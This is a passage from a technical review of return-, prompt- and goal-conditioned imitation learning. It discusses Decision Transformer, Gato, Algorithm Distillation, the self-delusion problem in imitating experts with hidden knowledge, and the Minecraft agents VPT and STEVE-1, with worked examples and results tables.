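The model's scores are not fairly comparable with the recorded agents' scores, because the recorded agents played with forced repeats, which made the task harder, and the team tested the model without them. An exact copy of the late agents might have beaten their recorded scores under those easier conditions. The paper reports no test of the recorded agents without forced repeats. Agents trained on a single game still scored higher than the multi-game model.

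The model's lead over the average of its data is also less certain than it looks from the headline figure, because the team trained the 200-million-parameter model only once. Five training runs of the 40-million-parameter version averaged 95%, slightly below the recorded play.

### New games

Lee and colleagues held back five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, to see how well the network would adapt to them. They trained it further on 1% of the recordings from each new game, again without filtering for quality. The paper gives this sample's size as a million steps in one place and roughly 500,000 in another. The model did better than several other pretrained networks and a version of Conservative Q-Learning trained from scratch.

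This shows that knowledge carries over between games, but it provides little evidence about selection. The network had never seen a demonstrator of the new games, so any expert play it reproduced had to come from the new recordings. The comparison also favoured return conditioning, because three of the baseline networks had learned general features of the games and then cloned all the new recordings, good and bad, while the conditioned model could select the better ones. Part of its lead may therefore come from selection within the new data rather than from what it learned on the other 41 games.

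### Later ways of choosing the target

The exponential formula is the same for every game, although a return of 100 is common in some games and never occurs in others. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) examined the targets that the released 200-million-parameter model chose at the start of an episode. In the two games they plotted, the model could select target returns between 60 and 100 that never occurred in the data. Its predicted returns also differed greatly from the recorded ones, so the formula could amplify small errors.

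They left the network as it was and changed only the targets. For each game, they labelled the last tenth of one agent's training episodes as expert play. The probability that a return R is expert is then a simple count:

p(expert | R) = (expert episodes with return R) / (all episodes with return R)

They also corrected the network's predicted returns. The program compares the predictions from the first 20 steps with the returns in the data, and the further apart they are, the more it relies on the data. If it relied on the data entirely, multiplying the two factors would give

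(expert episodes with return R) / (all episodes)

which is proportional to how often the expert got each return. The program would then ask for the scores that the late agent actually achieved, so the choice of target becomes an explicit choice of demonstrator.

On 39 games, Tatematsu and Wachi report that the average score rose from 135% to 173% of human level, a 28% gain. Scores rose by more than 10% in fourteen games and fell by more than 10% in four. Most of the gain comes from the counting rule, which reached 161% on its own, compared with 137% for the correction alone. However, averaging the middle half of the game scores printed in the paper gives a smaller gain of 11%, from about 99% to 110%. By either calculation, the model tends to play better when asked for what its experts achieved than when pushed towards the top of a scale shared by all games.

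Other methods also spare the user from choosing a return value. Like R²CSL, *Reinformer* (2024) targets the highest return-to-go available from the current state, but its model learns to predict that value with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (2025) applies return conditioning to a system that decides which notifications to send. Its users specify a quantile of the model's predicted returns, such as the 90th percentile, because raw return values are hard to interpret.

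All this work aims for high scores. Xu and Lee write that the model can achieve any return in the range it saw during training, but the original paper tests only the expert setting. Conditioning the model on the scores of mid-level agents would show whether it can also reproduce weaker play. Tatematsu and Wachi mention medium-level play as a possible extension.

### Taking the experts out of the data

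If conditioning mainly retrieves the expert stage of training, it should fail when the recordings stop before that stage. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) tested this on 40 of the games by comparing the 200-million-parameter Decision Transformer with an improved, 80-million-parameter version of Conservative Q-Learning. One dataset contained a full training run for each game, and the other contained only the first fifth of each run.

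| Training data | Average of the data | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full run | 93.5% | 111.8% | 114.1% |
| First fifth | 51% | 30.6% | 77.8% |

(The 111.8% comes from the same game scores as the earlier 126%. Leaving out one game, Road Runner, accounts for the difference.)

The two methods score nearly the same when the training data includes experts. When the experts are removed, the conditioned model loses 81 points and scores well below its training data, while Q-learning loses 36 points and still scores well above it. Both methods then had only a fifth as much data, so the smaller quantity alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Q-learning can combine useful pieces of mediocre games, but the conditioned model shows little sign of doing so on this scale, even though it sets a new target at every step.

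Retrieval doesn't explain the whole drop, however, because a model that retrieved the best of the remaining demonstrators should have scored above 51%. In Breakout, the conditioned model's score fell from 291 to 39, while a clone with a different network scored 275 after training on the same early recordings. Good play was therefore still available, but the conditioned model did not reproduce it. Its targets may be the reason, since the exponential formula favours returns near 100 even when few recorded episodes come close. The paper doesn't report which targets the model used.

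The results are better explained by the model retrieving expert play from its data than by it discovering new ways to play. The model does well only when the data include late-stage agents, and it improves when its targets match those agents' scores. It also learns from the weaker, earlier versions of the agents, since it beats a model trained to imitate only the best episodes. But all of this evidence consists of scores. Researchers could test retrieval more directly by running the saved versions of each DQN agent on the screens the model encounters and checking whether the model's moves agree most often with those of the late versions.

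## Gato: a demonstration as the prompt

Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from good and bad play and used a return to select the good play. Gato, from DeepMind, takes a recording of the task as its prompt instead of a return, and predicts what the demonstrator would do next. Reed, Zolna and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Generalist Agent* as a single network that uses the same weights for 604 tasks. It has about 1.2 billion parameters and plays Atari games, moves simulated robots, stacks blocks with a real robot arm, captions images and chats.

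### Choosing the demonstrators before training

Gato turns text, image patches, joint readings and button presses into tokens in a single sequence. It learns to predict the text and action tokens. For the control tasks, this is behaviour cloning, and most of the recorded behaviour came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning.

Reed and colleagues recorded the specialists while they were still learning, so the raw data included poor play. They then discarded every episode with a return below 80% of the task's expert return. They defined expert return as the specialist's best average return over a long run of episodes. If that average was 500, Gato learned only from episodes that scored 400 or more.

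Much of the selection among demonstrators therefore happened before training. The early, clumsy versions of each specialist are mostly missing from the data, so no prompt can make Gato imitate them. Lee and colleagues kept such versions in their Atari data, and their return-conditioned model did better with them than without. When a cloned model's input doesn't include returns, nothing marks the weak episodes as weak, so removing them is safer.

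### How a prompt works

Many of Gato's tasks share a body and a camera view. A simulated arm may have to open a drawer in one task and close it in another, and a single image doesn't always show which. Reed and colleagues used prompts to tell such tasks apart. They began a quarter of the training sequences with a piece of an episode from the same specialist on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode, where the drawer is already open, so they act as a goal. The other half came from random points in the episode. In tests on control tasks, they prompted Gato with a successful demonstration by default.

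In the notation used earlier, let d be the prompt, k the demonstrator and m the task. If the prompt comes from a separate episode, the weights become

p(k, m | h, d) ∝ p(k, m | h) · p(d | k, m)

A prompt favours demonstrators who were likely to produce that exact recording. This can be far more specific than a requested return, which favours any demonstrator who often earns it. Suppose a careful and a hasty demonstrator always earn the same return on a task, but the careful one takes each action in the prompt with probability 0.6 and the hasty one with probability 0.5. Twenty such actions favour the careful demonstrator by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1.

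### Scores as a share of the expert's

Reed and colleagues scored each control task on a scale where a random policy gets 0% and the specialist gets 100%, averaging over 50 episodes per task. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. Eight of the 604 are text and image datasets with no specialist to compare against, so 596 is the fairer total, but the share is about three quarters either way.

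On Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, Gato passed 50% on 44 of 45 tasks, 80% on 35 and 90% on three. On 30 DeepMind Control Suite tasks, which use simulated bodies, it passed 50% on 21 and 80% on 18. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 of 51 Atari games, but the specialists that produced the data played better.

There is no sign in these numbers that Gato improves on its demonstrators. It often did worse than even the weakest episodes it had learned from. Gato scored 80% or less on ten of the Meta-World tasks, although the filter had removed episodes below roughly that level. The two scales differ slightly because the score subtracts what a random policy earns. As with any policy trained by imitation, the shortfall could come from small errors that lead into unfamiliar states.

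### Task, body or demonstrator?

A Gato prompt contains information about the task, the body and the demonstrator, which nearly always changed together in training. The body is the easiest to rule out as the prompt's main contribution, because the model can already identify the body from the first observation. For example, a simulated cheetah and a simulated hand have different numbers of joint readings.

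To separate the task from the demonstrator, one would need to prompt the agent with demonstrations from two demonstrators who have different habits on the same task, and check whether the agent's habits change. Reed and colleagues did not report such a test. Their filter also left little difference in skill for a prompt to select.

The original Gato experiments did not show that a prompt alone can teach the agent a new task. The researchers judged its 1,024-token context too short for an informative demonstration, so they adapted Gato to new tasks by training it further. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes Gato as adapting to new tasks when prompted with an expert demonstration, which is more than the original experiments established.

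Two smaller experiments varied the skill shown in the prompt. In *Prompting Decision Transformer for Few-Shot Policy Generalization*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2022) put up to 15 steps of demonstration before a Decision Transformer's usual input, which they considered enough to identify a task but not enough to imitate. They tried prompts from expert, medium and random behaviour on the same tasks and found that prompt quality affected the results. This could mean that the prompt selects a level of skill. However, the prompts also contained returns-to-go, which directly indicate the level of skill, and random behaviour may identify the task less clearly.

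Laskin and colleagues built Expert Distillation, a Gato-like model that learns only from expert episodes and also takes rewards as input. They tested it in Dark Room, a 9 × 9 grid with an invisible goal. In each 20-step episode, the agent sees its own coordinates and gets a reward of 1 for each step on the goal. They filled the model's context with play from a policy somewhere between nearly random and nearly expert, then let the model take over. The model improved slightly on the policy in the prompt and then stayed at about that level.

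The prompt more likely supplied the task than selected a skill level, because this model had learned only from experts and so had no weak demonstrator to select. A weak policy seldom reaches the goal, so its recording, unlike an expert's, doesn't show where the goal is. On this reading, the agent's skill depended on how much of the task it could infer from the prompt.

### When an agent's guesses count as evidence

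The model did not search the room because it had few examples of searching to imitate. Its demonstrators had already learned where the goal was and had little reason to search. Worse, an agent that imitates experts with hidden knowledge can mistake its own guesses for signs of what they knew. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

In their smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. Before the choice, a model trained on this expert gives each box a probability of one half of holding the prize. When it watches the expert open box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model itself picks box 1 at random, it uses the same calculation and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half.

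With repeated choices, the error affects what the agent does next. Suppose one of two levers pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%. The expert knows which is which and pulls the better one 90% of the time. A model trained on the expert's pulls now plays alone. It pulls lever A, the worse one, twice and gets nothing both times. The table shows the probability it assigns to A being the better lever, first if it treats its own pulls like the expert's and then if it learns only from the payouts.

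| Event | Own pulls count as evidence | Only payouts count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 50% | 50% |
| Pulls A | 90% | 50% |
| A pays nothing | 75% | 25% |
| Pulls A again | 96% | 25% |
| A pays nothing again | 90% | 10% |

Each pull of A multiplies the odds that A is the better lever by 0.9/0.1 = 9, while each failure divides them by only 0.75/0.25 = 3. Each losing pull therefore triples the odds, making the agent more certain that A is better.

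Whether this traps the agent depends on how reliable the expert is compared with the payouts. Suppose the expert pulls the better lever with probability e, the better lever pays with probability r, and the worse one pays with probability 1 − r, where e and r are both above one half. Once the agent has nearly settled on the worse lever, its own pulls raise the log-odds of that lever by an average of (2e − 1) log(e/(1 − e)) per step, while the payouts lower them by an average of (2r − 1) log(r/(1 − r)). If e is smaller than r, the log-odds fall on average and the agent eventually finds the better lever. If e is larger, as in the table, the agent can stay on the worse lever forever, so a more reliable expert can be more dangerous to imitate.

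*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) reports this pattern in experiments and calls it the latching effect. In one setting, a model trained on recordings picked a random arm, repeated it indefinitely and did no better than chance. The method switched abruptly between working and failing depending on how informative the observations were, and it worked over a wider range when the expert was noisier.

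Ortega and colleagues ran a version with five arms and an expert who chose the best arm 60% of the time. In one of three runs, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. In another, it pulled a different wrong arm in 14 rounds. In the third, it found the best arm.

### Treating actions as interventions

The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an intervention, something done to the world from outside, which reveals nothing about its hidden causes. In the notation of causal inference, this is do(a). With θ for the hidden fact and o for the observed result, the two ways of updating are

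p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) · p(a | θ) · p(o | θ, a)

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) · p(o | θ, a)

The second line omits the factor p(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew θ would choose a. The agent can still learn from the results of its action. The right-hand column of the lever table uses this rule. In the five-arm experiment, all three runs that used this rule moved to the best arm.

An agent that updates this way and then acts as the expert would is using a form of Thompson sampling, an established exploration method. It draws one hypothesis about θ according to its current probability, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates on the result.

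Training a network to do this is harder. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which the agent draws its own action and continues from there, while an expert who knows θ states what the ideal action would have been. The training loss uses the expert's action, but the memory records the action the agent took. The recorded actions therefore never line up with the hidden fact during training, so the network doesn't learn to treat them as evidence about it.

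This needs an expert available during training, because recordings alone are not enough. If the expert in a recording opened box 2 and the agent picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what happens next. A recording that starts with box 1 can't be used instead, because the prize was probably in box 1 in that episode. More recordings of the same kind don't help, so further assumptions are needed. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) proves that the right policy can be recovered if the hidden fact stays fixed while the agent acts and the environment satisfies a recurrence condition, which makes it possible to judge any sequence of actions under each possible value of the fact.

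The problem does not arise if the experts acted only on information that the agent also has. It is small if the observations identify the task, as when an Atari screen shows which game Gato is playing. In the remaining cases, a successful demonstration in the prompt helps. An expert chose the actions in the demonstration, so the model is right to treat them as evidence of what the expert knew. But once Gato starts to act, its own actions join the same sequence, and nothing in the input distinguishes them from the expert's.

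Whether an agent should count its own actions as evidence depends on the hidden variable that distinguishes the demonstrators. Doing so is a mistake when the variable is a fact about the world, such as which lever is better, because pulling a lever doesn't make it better. It does little harm when the variable is only a style, such as passing obstacles on the left, and it keeps the agent's behaviour consistent. Real demonstrators can differ in both respects at once, and a network trained only to predict actions is not trained to distinguish them.

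### A demonstrator who is still learning

Another solution is to change the demonstrators. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) hid part of the task from the people giving demonstrations, such as the shape of the hole in a peg-insertion task or most of the view in a maze game. The demonstrators had to explore, and policies cloned from them did better on unseen tasks than policies cloned from fully informed experts. If too much is hidden, though, demonstrators may wander almost at random.

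Algorithm Distillation, the main method of Laskin and colleagues, uses a demonstrator that starts out with no knowledge of the task. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from the first random moves to the final skilled ones. A transformer then learned to predict each action from a stretch of history that covered several episodes:

loss = −Σₜ log p(aₜ | all observations, actions and rewards in the preceding context)

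The input contains rewards but no return-to-go, and the user requests nothing. To predict the next action well, the network has to estimate how good the learner currently is and how it is about to improve. When the network starts a new task with an empty context, it produces its own history and acts as the learner would at each point. Its scores rise from episode to episode while its weights stay fixed, a process called in-context reinforcement learning.

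Multi-Game Decision Transformer also learned from whole training runs, but its four-step input was too short to show an agent improving, so successive versions of the agent looked like separate demonstrators. When the context covers several episodes, they become a single demonstrator that improves. In one of the grid rooms, in-context learning began to appear once the context was about an episode long, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes.

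In Dark Room, Laskin and colleagues gave Algorithm Distillation and Expert Distillation the same prompts. Expert Distillation stayed near the level of the prompt, while Algorithm Distillation improved on every prompt until it was nearly optimal, and got there faster from a better start. The models differed only in whether their training data came from experts, who kept playing as before, or from learners, who improved. The result is therefore good evidence that what a sequence model does with a prompt depends on what its demonstrators did after similar histories.

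On a new task, there is no recorded version of the learner for the context to pick out, which makes it harder to describe this as selection. A larger test used an invisible key and an invisible door, which can be arranged in 6,561 ways. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of these, and the model came close to the best possible score on mostly new arrangements. In a choice among ten arms, the better arms in training were nearly always odd-numbered. When the even-numbered arms were better instead, the model still did nearly as well as the algorithm it had learned from. Expert Distillation did poorly in both versions.

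*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) makes a more exact comparison with the teacher by training transformers to reproduce the updates of two standard learning rules. On 100 new problems, the transformers stayed close to the teacher's performance over long runs and approached the best policy, so they had learned a rule for improving policies rather than the policies that rule had produced.

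Algorithm Distillation ended slightly below its source algorithm but needed fewer steps to learn. In the grid rooms, 100 copies of the source agent explored in parallel and shared what they learned, but the model trained on each copy's history separately. It learned faster because each history showed quicker progress than that copy's own experience could explain. Some of the knowledge behind a copy's actions also remained hidden from the model, because the copy might head for a goal that another copy had found. The method still worked, presumably because rewards in these rooms soon correct a wrong guess.

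Long contexts take a lot of compute, and Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, identify them as the main obstacle to using Algorithm Distillation in longer tasks. They added a second transformer that compresses old history into a few tokens. Their model matched the final performance of ordinary Algorithm Distillation with a much shorter context window.

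### In-context learning across hundreds of tasks

The broadest recent test uses a different training scheme, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer of 2023. The network receives the present state and a set of past steps from a task, which may come from poor or even random play. As in counterfactual teaching, it learns to predict what an expert at that task would do in the present state, even when the actions in the context are not the expert's.

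In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter model this way on 209 tasks from ten domains, including driving, controlling robot hands and heating buildings. They kept another 46 tasks for testing. With 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, the model reached 102% of the demonstrator's score on the new driving tasks, 100% on a set of control problems, and 92% and 78% on two kinds of building management. On new Meta-World tasks, it scored 63% higher than an earlier model of theirs that used Algorithm Distillation.

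In eight of the ten domains, the model did about as well with an empty context as with demonstrations, apparently because it could infer the task from its observations and rewards. It needed demonstrations for new Meta-World tasks and for two-handed manipulation. When only the goal position was new, it reached 85% on Meta-World without demonstrations, slightly above another model that had access to 100 expert episodes. All the new tasks came from domains in the training data, and Polubarov and colleagues describe the model's ability to explore as still limited.

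This training also changes what a prompt can select. In Gato's data, the prompt and the actions to predict came from the same specialist, so a network could learn to match the skill shown in the prompt. *Vintix II* took its contexts from demonstrators acting with varying amounts of added noise, but always trained the model to predict the action without noise. The model can still use the context to identify its task, but training discourages it from matching the skill shown there, because copying a noisy prompt would have increased the loss.

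In theory, a perfectly trained model of this kind uses Bayes' rule to weigh hypotheses about the task, then chooses among the actions an expert would take under each, in proportion to those weights. This has the same form as the mixture of demonstrators. Polubarov and colleagues found that their model's choices narrowed as its context grew, as this account predicts. That is weak evidence for the account, because almost any learner's choices narrow with more data.

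Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, devised stricter tests for tasks with a few arms. If the rewards don't depend on the order of the pulls, shuffling the history should leave the action probabilities unchanged. If the model extends the history with its own predicted actions and rewards, those probabilities should stay the same on average, because predictions add no information. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer failed the shuffling test, and two variants that also predict rewards failed both, even where their results closely matched Thompson sampling. Designing the models to ignore order did not remove the failures. These models were much smaller than *Vintix II*, but they show that an agent can perform like one that weighs its hypotheses correctly without following the formula, so matching scores don't establish that a network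 keeps consistent weights over tasks or demonstrators.

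## Goal conditioning and the Minecraft agent STEVE-1

Gato's prompts show a demonstrator performing the task, whereas a goal-conditioned agent receives only the desired end result. Its training data come from hindsight relabelling, which treats any recorded episode as a demonstration of reaching the state it ended in. If a robot arm is meant to push a block to the left but knocks it to the right, the recording is still a good example of pushing right.

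The idea goes back to Kaelbling (1993), but early methods used the new labels to recompute rewards. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, used them for plain imitation. Their program picks a goal, runs the current policy and records the episode. It then pairs each action with every later state as its goal, so a 50-step episode gives 1,225 examples. A network learns to predict the action from the current state and the goal, and the cycle repeats with the new policy.

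A relabelled episode is a perfect demonstration only in that the agent is at the goal when time runs out, however long a detour it took. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a deterministic task, with data that cover every action, a policy that fits the relabelled data exactly has the best possible chance of ending at the goal. On five simulated tasks, their method generally matched or beat two standard reinforcement learning methods, though one of them did slightly better at opening a door. Paster and colleagues point out that when chance affects the outcome, conditioning on goals has the same problem with luck as conditioning on returns.

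### What a goal reveals about the demonstrator

Let β(a | s) be the behaviour policy and p(g | s, a) the chance that the demonstrators go on to reach goal g after taking action a in state s. By Bayes' rule, a policy that has learned the relabelled data exactly is

π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) · p(g | s, a)

This is the return-conditioning formula with a goal in place of the return, and it likewise gives more weight to demonstrators who reach the goal more often.

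Suppose a woodcutter and a miner each supplied half the recordings. The woodcutter ends 90% of episodes in the forest and 10% in the mine, and the miner does the reverse. Asking for the forest puts a weight of 0.9 on the woodcutter. Suppose instead that the second demonstrator is also a woodcutter, who ends 90% of episodes in the forest too but runs and jumps where the first one walks. Asking for the forest then leaves the weight on each at one half, so the request doesn't affect whether the agent walks or runs.

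A goal identifies a demonstrator only if the demonstrators differ in what they reach. A more detailed goal can reveal more about how they act. For example, if the request also includes the number of steps remaining, a short deadline favours demonstrators who run. A picture of the forest with an iron axe in view favours those who carry one.

### When the demonstrators had other aims

Relabelling ignores what a demonstrator was trying to do. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this can make an agent worse. They treat each round of training as two steps. The first averages the agent's policies for all its goals into one behaviour policy, and the second reweights that average by the chance of reaching the requested goal. The reweighting always helps, but sometimes not enough to make up for the harm done by the averaging.

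A small example, with two success rates taken from one of theirs, shows how. Action 1 reaches goal A 70% of the time and goal B 30% of the time. Action 2 reaches goal B 40% of the time and otherwise reaches neither. The agent starts with the best policy, action 1 for A and action 2 for B, and is asked for each goal in half of the episodes. Of all episodes, 15% then reach B through action 1 and 20% through action 2. After relabelling, an agent asked for B takes action 1 with probability 15/35, which it never did before.

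| Round of training | Chance of action 1 when asked for B | Success at B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 43% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 78% | 32.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 30.0% |

More data would not help, since these are exact probabilities. The example is consistent with Russo's proof that success conditioning never lowers the success rate relative to the policy that produced the data. Here that policy is the average of the two demonstrators, which reaches B 35% of the time. The first round improves on that rate, but the resulting policy still reaches B less often than the demonstrator who was trying to reach it.

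The proposed correction trains a second network, π_N(a | s), to imitate the same data without a goal. Dividing the goal-conditioned policy by this one cancels the average and leaves something proportional to the chance of reaching the goal. The corrected policy applies that ratio to β(a | s, g), the policy the agent was following when asked for g:

new policy ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

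In the example, the agent never took action 1 when asked for B, so the corrected policy doesn't either, and success stays at 40%. To prove convergence in general, Eysenbach and colleagues also have to discard episodes that the policy for the relabelled goal would have been much more or less likely to produce than the policy that produced them, though they found this unnecessary in practice.

The correction brought a median improvement of only 3% on the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues used. The improvement was 149% when the data contained mostly bad actions, and 62% when the goals came from a narrower range. The original method therefore works well when its data are balanced, as they are in the usual benchmarks.

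The correction also requires a record of what each demonstrator was trying to do. Recordings of people playing a game seldom include one.

### A base model without a goal

Minecraft is an open-ended game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools that give access to better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a model to imitate human play from online videos, which don't record the player's key presses or mouse movements. They paid contractors to play while software logged these inputs, and trained a network on 1,962 hours of the recordings to infer actions from video. They then used the network to label about 70,000 hours of online play, and trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate it. Training took nine days on 720 graphics processors.

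The resulting VPT model plays with no apparent plan. It cuts down trees, swims, hunts animals, eats berries and sometimes makes a crafting table. It makes 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Users can't give it a task because its only input is its observations so far.

Baker and colleagues tried to make a smaller version steerable by training it further on captioned videos, since players often announce what they are about to do. It collected more seeds when given the text "I'm going to collect seeds". But they could not get it to hunt or gather flowers on request, and when asked for a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one if it had the materials. In the formula, the habit β(a | s) outweighed the request's small effect.

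### How STEVE-1 follows a goal

STEVE-1 (Lifshitz, Paster et al., 2023) is a VPT model trained further on goals. Its goals come from MineCLIP, a separate model that converts Minecraft clips and text into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. Each goal is the embedding of a 16-frame clip, less than a second of play.

The further training used 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play. Of these, 39 million came from contractors building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe, and the rest came from various VPT models. The program cuts each episode into stretches of 15 to 200 steps, at most ten seconds, and labels every step with the embedding of the clip that ends its stretch, so no person has to label the data. A single added layer feeds this embedding into the network as the goal, and the network learns to predict the recorded action as before.

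A small second network handles written instructions by translating a text's embedding into the embedding of a matching clip. Its training data were 2,000 clips described by people and about 50,000 automatically matched text-clip pairs. The whole process cost $60 in rented computing, which Lifshitz and colleagues estimate added about 1% to the cost of the base model.

Even then the agent often ignored its goal and fell back on its usual behaviour. The remedy came from image generators and is called classifier-free guidance. During training the program hides the goal a tenth of the time, so the same network also learns to act without one. At run time it computes both sets of action scores and exaggerates the difference:

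guided score = (1 + λ) · score with goal − λ · score without goal

These scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant. If the network has learned its data exactly, the guided policy is therefore

β(a | h) · p(g | h, a)^(1+λ)

rescaled to sum to 1, where h is the history. With λ = 6, an action that makes the goal 20% more likely gains a factor of 1.2⁷, or about 3.6, instead of 1.2. For a single choice this is what seven rounds of success conditioning would give, without collecting any new episodes. Guidance uses the same ratio as the correction of Eysenbach and colleagues, but it doesn't need to know what the demonstrators intended.

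Performance was best with λ between 5 and 7 and declined at higher values. The table shows how many times more of each item STEVE-1 collected, or how many times farther it travelled, when asked to.

| Measure | Compared with VPT without a goal | Compared with VPT trained on captions | Compared with STEVE-1 without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 75 | 3.3 | 7.5 |
| Wood | 4.9 | 4.4 | 15 |
| Seeds | 22 | 8.1 | 23 |
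| Distance | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

The captioned model had episodes twice as long, so the second column understates STEVE-1's lead. The first and last columns may not use the same prompts, but together they suggest that without guidance, STEVE-1 would gather less wood than an undirected VPT model and no more seeds. Much of STEVE-1's success at following goals comes from guidance amplifying the goal's weak effect.

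Lifshitz and colleagues report that STEVE-1 reliably completed 12 of 13 tasks, judged on ten episodes per prompt. Eleven of the tasks are short, such as digging or looking at the sky, and the other two need a sequence of goals. STEVE-1 almost always failed when prompted directly to build a tower or make planks, but it built towers in 50% of episodes when first prompted to collect dirt and made planks in 70% when first prompted to collect wood.

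STEVE-1 could not build a house or obtain a diamond. When shown a clip of someone hitting a cow, it might hit whichever animal was nearest. Its results also depended on wording, with "get dirt" yielding 9 blocks on average and a longer prompt that repeated the request in several ways yielding 27.

### Selected or taught?

Lifshitz and colleagues believe that most of STEVE-1's abilities come from pretraining. They tested this by giving a network with random initial weights only the training that STEVE-1 received after pretraining. The network learned the easier task of collecting dirt fairly well, but it could not find and chop down trees, which the pretrained versions could do.

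The sizes of the gains also suggest selection. If an agent already spends a fifth of its time gathering wood, selecting that activity can raise its harvest about fivefold at most, whereas an activity that takes up 1% of its time can grow a hundredfold. VPT often gathers wood and seldom digs for dirt, and the gains were 4.9-fold for wood and 75-fold for dirt. But further training could also have produced these gains by teaching the agent to do the tasks better, and the contractors recorded in the additional data were skilled players. Wood and dirt collection also stayed roughly level for the first 60 million frames of training and then rose quickly. The network may have been learning to connect goals with skills it already had, or improving the skills themselves.

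Baker and colleagues' experiments show both outcomes. After further training on videos of the early game, which were part of the pretraining data, the model collected 4.3 times as many logs as the base model but showed no new behaviour. After further training on data from contractors building houses, it made 213 times as many crafting tables as the base model and began to make wooden and stone tools, which the base model never did. This new behaviour did not come entirely from the further training, because stone tools appeared only when the base model had been trained on the full 70,000 hours of video.

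A cleaner test would remove every clip of tree-felling from the further training and then ask the agent for wood. An agent that still felled trees must have learned how in pretraining. Lifshitz and colleagues removed all instructions containing "dirt" or "dig" from the text translator's data, and STEVE-1 still dug on request, but the policy had still trained on digging. Researchers could also repeatedly place the base model at a crafting table with the right materials and count how often it makes the tool. Even one success in a hundred attempts would show that the behaviour is available for selection, but if the model never makes the tool, the behaviour probably has to be taught.

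Training by reward is also less likely to work for behaviours that the base model rarely produces. Baker and colleagues rewarded VPT for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. Starting from the base model, the agent learned to mine iron ore and build a furnace but never smelted the ore, probably because the base model almost never did so by chance. Starting from the version trained further on early-game videos, the agent made the pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes, while one that started from random weights earned almost no reward. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a similar limit on return conditioning, which selects behaviour represented in the data but does not supply missing exploration.

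In STEVE-1, a goal selects an activity, and there is little sign that it selects a particular player. Lifshitz and colleagues deliberately weakened the link to individual demonstrators. When they generated episodes with VPT models, they switched between two models at random, about once every 1,000 steps, and sometimes spun the agent round. They wanted the data to include sudden changes of task, to make the agent easier to steer. In such data the history is less useful for predicting what comes next, so training should make the network rely more on the goal.

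STEVE-1 does copy how a player acts when the goal clip shows it. If the clip showed someone hitting a block without breaking it, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks, even though the user hadn't meant to ask for that. The network had learned what people do in the seconds before a scene like that one.

### Later agents

Several projects choose the goals differently. *CrafterDojo* (2025) rebuilt STEVE-1 in a simpler game where players can finish three tasks in three steps. Cutting the recordings at random points put several tasks under one goal, so *CrafterDojo* cut them at events instead. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model write the instruction that a recorded segment turned out to fulfil. Some robot models now take images of intermediate goals.

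A planner can also supply the sequence of goals that STEVE-1 lacks. In a comparison in *Optimus-2* (2025), STEVE-1 obtained diamonds in 11% of attempts with the best planner it was paired with, and in none when a general vision-language model chose its goals.

*Attacca* (Seo and Yoon, 2026) points out a weakness in hindsight relabelling. A goal clip from the same episode as the demonstration shows the same landscape, so an agent can learn to match the background rather than look for the target. Seo and Yoon instead paired each demonstration with an image of the same kind of target from a different world. They tested agents that began with the target out of view, and counted only episodes in which the agent reached its goal without touching the wrong kind of object.

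| Task | STEVE-1, trained further on the same data | Attacca |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| Hunting | 5.5% | 47.5% |
| Placing blocks | 0.0% | 47.0% |

Attacca also learned to mark the target in its view and to distinguish searching from approaching, so the new goal images account for only part of the gap. STEVE-1 was also at a disadvantage because its original training never set a goal more than ten seconds away. Among the 2025 and 2026 agents considered here, Attacca is the closest strong successor to STEVE-1's method of imitating recorded play conditioned on a visual goal.

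*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) extended VPT's pretraining on gameplay video to 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, the model's success rate was up to 52% higher in relative terms than that of models trained from scratch. Unlike STEVE-1, it does not take written instructions.

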